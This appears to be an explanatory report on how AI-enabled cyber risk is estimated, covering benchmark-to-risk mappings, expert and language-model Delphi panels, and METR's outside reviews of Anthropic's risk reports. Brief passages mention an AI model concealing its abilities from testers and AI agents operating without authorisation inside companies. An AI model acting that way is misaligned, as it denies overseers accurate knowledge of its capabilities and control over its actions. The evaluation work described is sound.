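An attack's chance of success is also a product of the chances of its steps, because the attack fails if any necessary step fails. If an attack has ten steps, and each succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier steps have succeeded, the attack succeeds about 35% of the time. Raising each step's chance to 95% raises the attack's chance to about 60%.

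Analysts first estimate these factors for a world without AI, using incident reports and past cases, and a security expert reviews the results. SaferAI tested one reviewer by replacing three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons for them, with false ones, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who catches only 37% of errors would catch all three one time in twenty.

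The next step is to estimate how AI changes each factor. Because the factors are multiplied together, small increases compound. Suppose ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $300,000 of damage. The expected harm is $30 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by a fifth, the expected harm rises to about $62 million.

Nobody can observe how a future AI model will change these factors, so SaferAI ties the estimates to benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. It used Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Analysts choose about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark. For each task, they ask experts what value a factor would have if this were the hardest task the attackers' AI could solve more than nine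 times out of ten. The answers map benchmark performance to risk. When a new model comes out, analysts can test it and look up the estimates without reconvening the panel.

The experts follow the IDEA protocol, with a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. Taking all the values from one expert at a time preserves the links between that expert's answers, since someone who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the others. Every expert counts equally, because the method does not use seed questions to weight them.

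The result is an estimate rather than a proof, because nearly every number comes from judgement or patchy records and the mathematics only combines them. The simulation shows how uncertain the experts are about average yearly harm, but it does not produce an upper bound δ on the probability of any outcome.

The risk model also simplifies in ways that can make the estimate too low. It omits any route to harm that nobody listed. The experts' ranges describe average damage, so they can miss rare, enormous losses. The model ignores the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. Suppose there is an equal chance of 10 groups with a 2% success rate or 30 groups with a 10% success rate, and each group makes 200 attempts a year. The average is 320 successful attacks a year, but multiplying the average number of groups by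 the average success rate and the 200 attempts gives 240. Finally, if testers fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the AI model conceals them, the estimates for every factor will be too low.

### Two groups, two readings of one benchmark

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, had already tried this kind of question on a single step of an attack, the development of malicious software. They invited 20 experts, of whom eleven accepted and seven answered every question. They excluded the answers of two participants who had misunderstood what they were asked.

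The experts were told to assume a 25% chance of success without AI. They estimated 30% to 35% with the models available at the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The last range was wide largely because two groups that had held separate discussions disagreed. The published answers for the second-hardest task are below.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
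| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. If either group had met alone, an observer could easily have mistaken its members' agreement for accuracy.

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI model that could solve such hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were too self-contained to show much about real attacks, which involve many connected problems. The groups disagreed about what the benchmark measures, so a more precise score would not have settled it. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real harm, such as controlled studies of how well people perform with and without AI.

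Some of the disagreement came from the wording. Participants wanted to know how strong the target's defences were, how much time the attackers had, and whether the AI model could solve the task every time or only once. Some also felt pushed to raise their estimates from one task to the next because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

### Nine experts, 50 estimates each

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) then built nine complete scenarios. They used a human panel for only one, ransomware attacks on small companies, because suitable experts are scarce and the work is demanding. Nine of the 43 experts they approached accepted. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability. With four answers per estimate and two rounds, that came to 400 numbers per person, plus written reasons.

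The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for one factor at every level of AI capability.

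Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group average, as people might if they knew they were outliers. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. This check measures consistency with the group rather than calibration, since the whole group could be far from the truth.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used five simulated experts, all played by one language model given different professional backgrounds. The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison with human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Once the estimates were multiplied together, the human panel's figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's.

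In two scenarios, the simulated panel's figures implied that the best AI of October 2025 would reduce the harm from attacks. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the estimated reduction came from the narrow ranges the simulated experts gave. If the original estimate allows for a few very large losses, replacing it with a narrow range around a typical loss lowers the average even if nothing has become safer. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

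### A panel of 272

A study can include far more people if it asks less of each one. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to take part in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, and 214 completed every round. The study covered 24 risks, from privacy violations to weapons. Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

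For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. If organisations and governments took no new precautions, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the average was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

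The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The interval shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of experts, not how far it might be from the truth. Experts' overall severity scores clustered near the middle of the scale, but they differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was, and the average doesn't show this main disagreement.

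The response format may have influenced the results too. An expert who cautiously put at least five points at every level would give every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, whatever the evidence. The boundaries between levels can also affect the results. After pilot tests, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

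Readers also cannot combine the figures into a total, because many of the risks share causes and the study did not ask about them jointly. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and acknowledge that this may have made the estimates less well calibrated. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have the best records in forecasting contests. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. Those figures are not directly comparable with the study's estimates, because one tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people.

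In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Nobody can yet score that forecast or the Delphi panel's forecast, which runs until September 2030. Shorter-range questions put to the same people, such as predicting benchmark scores, can serve as seed questions, but skill at those may not carry over to unprecedented catastrophes.

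### When models outgrow the questions

An elicited mapping covers only the range of ability that the experts considered. In the pilot study, the hardest task had taken the fastest human team five and a half hours. An AI model that can reliably solve that task is at the end of the mapping, and any stronger model gets the same risk estimate. If risk rises with ability, that estimate is at best a lower limit for the stronger model. Analysts could extend the mapping, but the extension would not rest on any expert's answer.

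SaferAI therefore selects benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. But scores can rise quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, solved 55% to 60%. A panel needs up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, so its answers may cover only a few generations of models.

Analysts can't always tell how close a model is to the end of the mapping. For BountyBench, Murray and colleagues used 12.5% as the best score at the time. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) lists three scores for the same AI system: 12.5% for finding flaws, 47.5% for exploiting them and 90% for fixing them. A system can therefore be near the top score on one part of a benchmark while doing poorly on another. Models may also solve tasks in a different order from the one analysts assumed, or score well because their training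 data included the answers.

The mapping can become outdated even if models stay within its range. Ransom payments fluctuate from year to year, and both criminals and defenders change their methods. An auditor should therefore check the date of the estimates and the hardest task they covered, and ask for a new elicitation once models can solve that task.

### Language models as panellists

Renewing the estimates would be much easier without human panels, since a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz replaced all the participants with language models. Five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, gave the estimates, and another instance of the model, acting as mediator, summarised their answers between rounds.

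To test the estimates, Lorenz and Fritz used questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a security benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from other systems' scores and descriptions. For the two frontier models they used as panellists, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three benchmarks. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the average of the other systems' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

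Memory probably explains little of this. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall Cybench scores without other information, the errors were 2.7 and 4.2 times as large. But the test used a single round without discussion, so it is evidence about the models' estimates, not the Delphi procedure. Predicting one system's score from those of similar systems is also much easier than estimating how many criminals will adopt a new tool.

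The panellists were much worse at stating their uncertainty. Their ranges of plausible values contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals. Using the upper end of a range as a safety limit would be a mistake, because the true score could be higher.

Disagreement within a simulated panel is not a reliable measure of uncertainty either. In the first round, estimates from different personas played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from different models playing the same persona differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Five personas of one model are therefore a poor substitute for five independent experts, and comparing different models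 gives a better indication of uncertainty.

### A factor of three from one sentence

Lorenz and Fritz also gave their simulated panels the same ransomware questions as the nine human experts. The panels gave similar answers on most probabilities but much lower ones on the size of ransoms. According to the instructions, 30% of victims paid, and the average payment among them was $550,000. The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts took this to mean the average among victims who paid, as the study intended. In each simulated panel, four of the five experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000.

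The discussion then made one panel's estimates worse. One Claude panellist had interpreted the question as intended and estimated $575,000 for the least capable AI. After reading the mediator's summary, it lowered its estimate to $275,000 because the original figure was an outlier. A GPT-5.1 panellist in the same position kept its estimate and explained that others might have included victims who did not pay.

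When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and asked it again, every panellist gave a starting estimate within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's median stayed within 6% of the human median at all five levels of AI ability. Claude's median rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level, so part of the gap reflected a real difference in judgement.

They found the cause by reading the models' reasoning as well as their written justifications. None of the Claude panellists' justifications mentioned the calculation. An auditor with only the final answers and justifications would have seen broad agreement and no sign that most of the panel had answered a different question. An auditor of a simulated panel therefore needs the full reasoning, the exact prompts and the first-round answers. Asking the same question in two different wordings also takes little effort and can expose a misunderstanding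 before anyone uses the number.

### What agreement with people can show

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the pilot study on malicious software. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so the model's estimates must have been further from the other group's. SaferAI's simulated panel, which used a different model, had instead resembled the more cautious human experts. Both teams could report agreement with people, although their panels gave quite different answers.

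Such agreement shows that a model can interpret the evidence much as some experts do, which is useful for repeating a human study cheaply or applying the same reasoning to more scenarios. It does not show that either the model or the experts are right. Language models learn from text that experts write and read, so a mistake common in the field can appear in both panels. SaferAI's methodology paper warns that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

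Disagreement can be more informative, as with the ransom question, because it shows the analyst what to investigate. But the stated reasons do not always explain the disagreement. At the highest level of AI ability, the human median for the number of criminal groups was 30, up from 10 without AI. GPT-5.1 estimated 27 and Claude estimated 175. Both models mentioned the same obstacles, such as police action and a limited market, but differed widely on how much these would limit the number of groups.

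### How to test a risk model

Numerical risk estimates are useful because they can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, analysts have a reason to review it, whereas a warning of "significant" harm is compatible with almost any outcome. SaferAI hopes to register predictions in advance for studies that compare people's performance with and without AI. One of its scenarios predicts that a particular type of ransomware attack will increase substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security firms should be able to detect that increase.

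Even a correct prediction would be hard to interpret. AI abilities, defences and criminal behaviour all change together, so attacks could increase for reasons other than AI. They could also stay level because defenders improved, a change that SaferAI's scenarios do not model in detail. Direct experiments avoid some of these problems but can test only existing AI models, and some scenarios, such as espionage by a major state, are impractical to test.

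Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found that validation was one of the main unresolved problems. They compare SaferAI's method with a competing one that sets limits on acceptable risk using a Bayesian network, a diagram of how events influence one another with a probability for each link. Bayesian networks, which SaferAI's scenarios also use, can incorporate new evidence as it arrives, but they still depend on probabilities that experts find hard to judge accurately.

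The nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when it began to calculate the risk of reactor accidents, but its engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not possible for general-purpose AI, which people use for many tasks in changing surroundings. A risk model could therefore estimate every listed scenario well and still omit an important one.

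They also argue that technical questions cannot be separated from who builds and checks the models. They want independent evaluators, different levels of disclosure for different readers, and institutions that keep the models up to date. Four of the paper's 11 authors work at SaferAI, so the paper is not an independent assessment of SaferAI's method.

### Outside review of a developer's judgement

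Developers also judge risk without a formal panel. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports on its own systems. Its February 2026 report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. This criticism of the argument does not by itself mean that the risk was high. METR (2026) published the original review and an updated version in May, and the update took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

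Anthropic's next report appeared in August 2026 and covered the situation up to 15 July. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a trust that helps oversee the company could have requested an external review but had not done so. METR reviewed two sections anyway. For the section on misaligned behaviour, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions.

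METR had much more access for the section on automated research, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

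The public and private versions differed partly in wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases fit 1.97, but readers could tell from "roughly two" that the factor might already be above two. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by publishing a range with a probability attached.

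In its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. If that pace continues, benchmark mappings will also run out about twice as fast. Outside reviews will go out of date sooner too. Almost four months had passed by the time METR published its conclusions about the July models.

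Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this finding and must rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. A second reviewer with the same access could form an independent view before seeing METR's, which would show how much the conclusion depends on who reviews the evidence.

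Some outside reviews are less heavily redacted. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might operate without authorisation. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.
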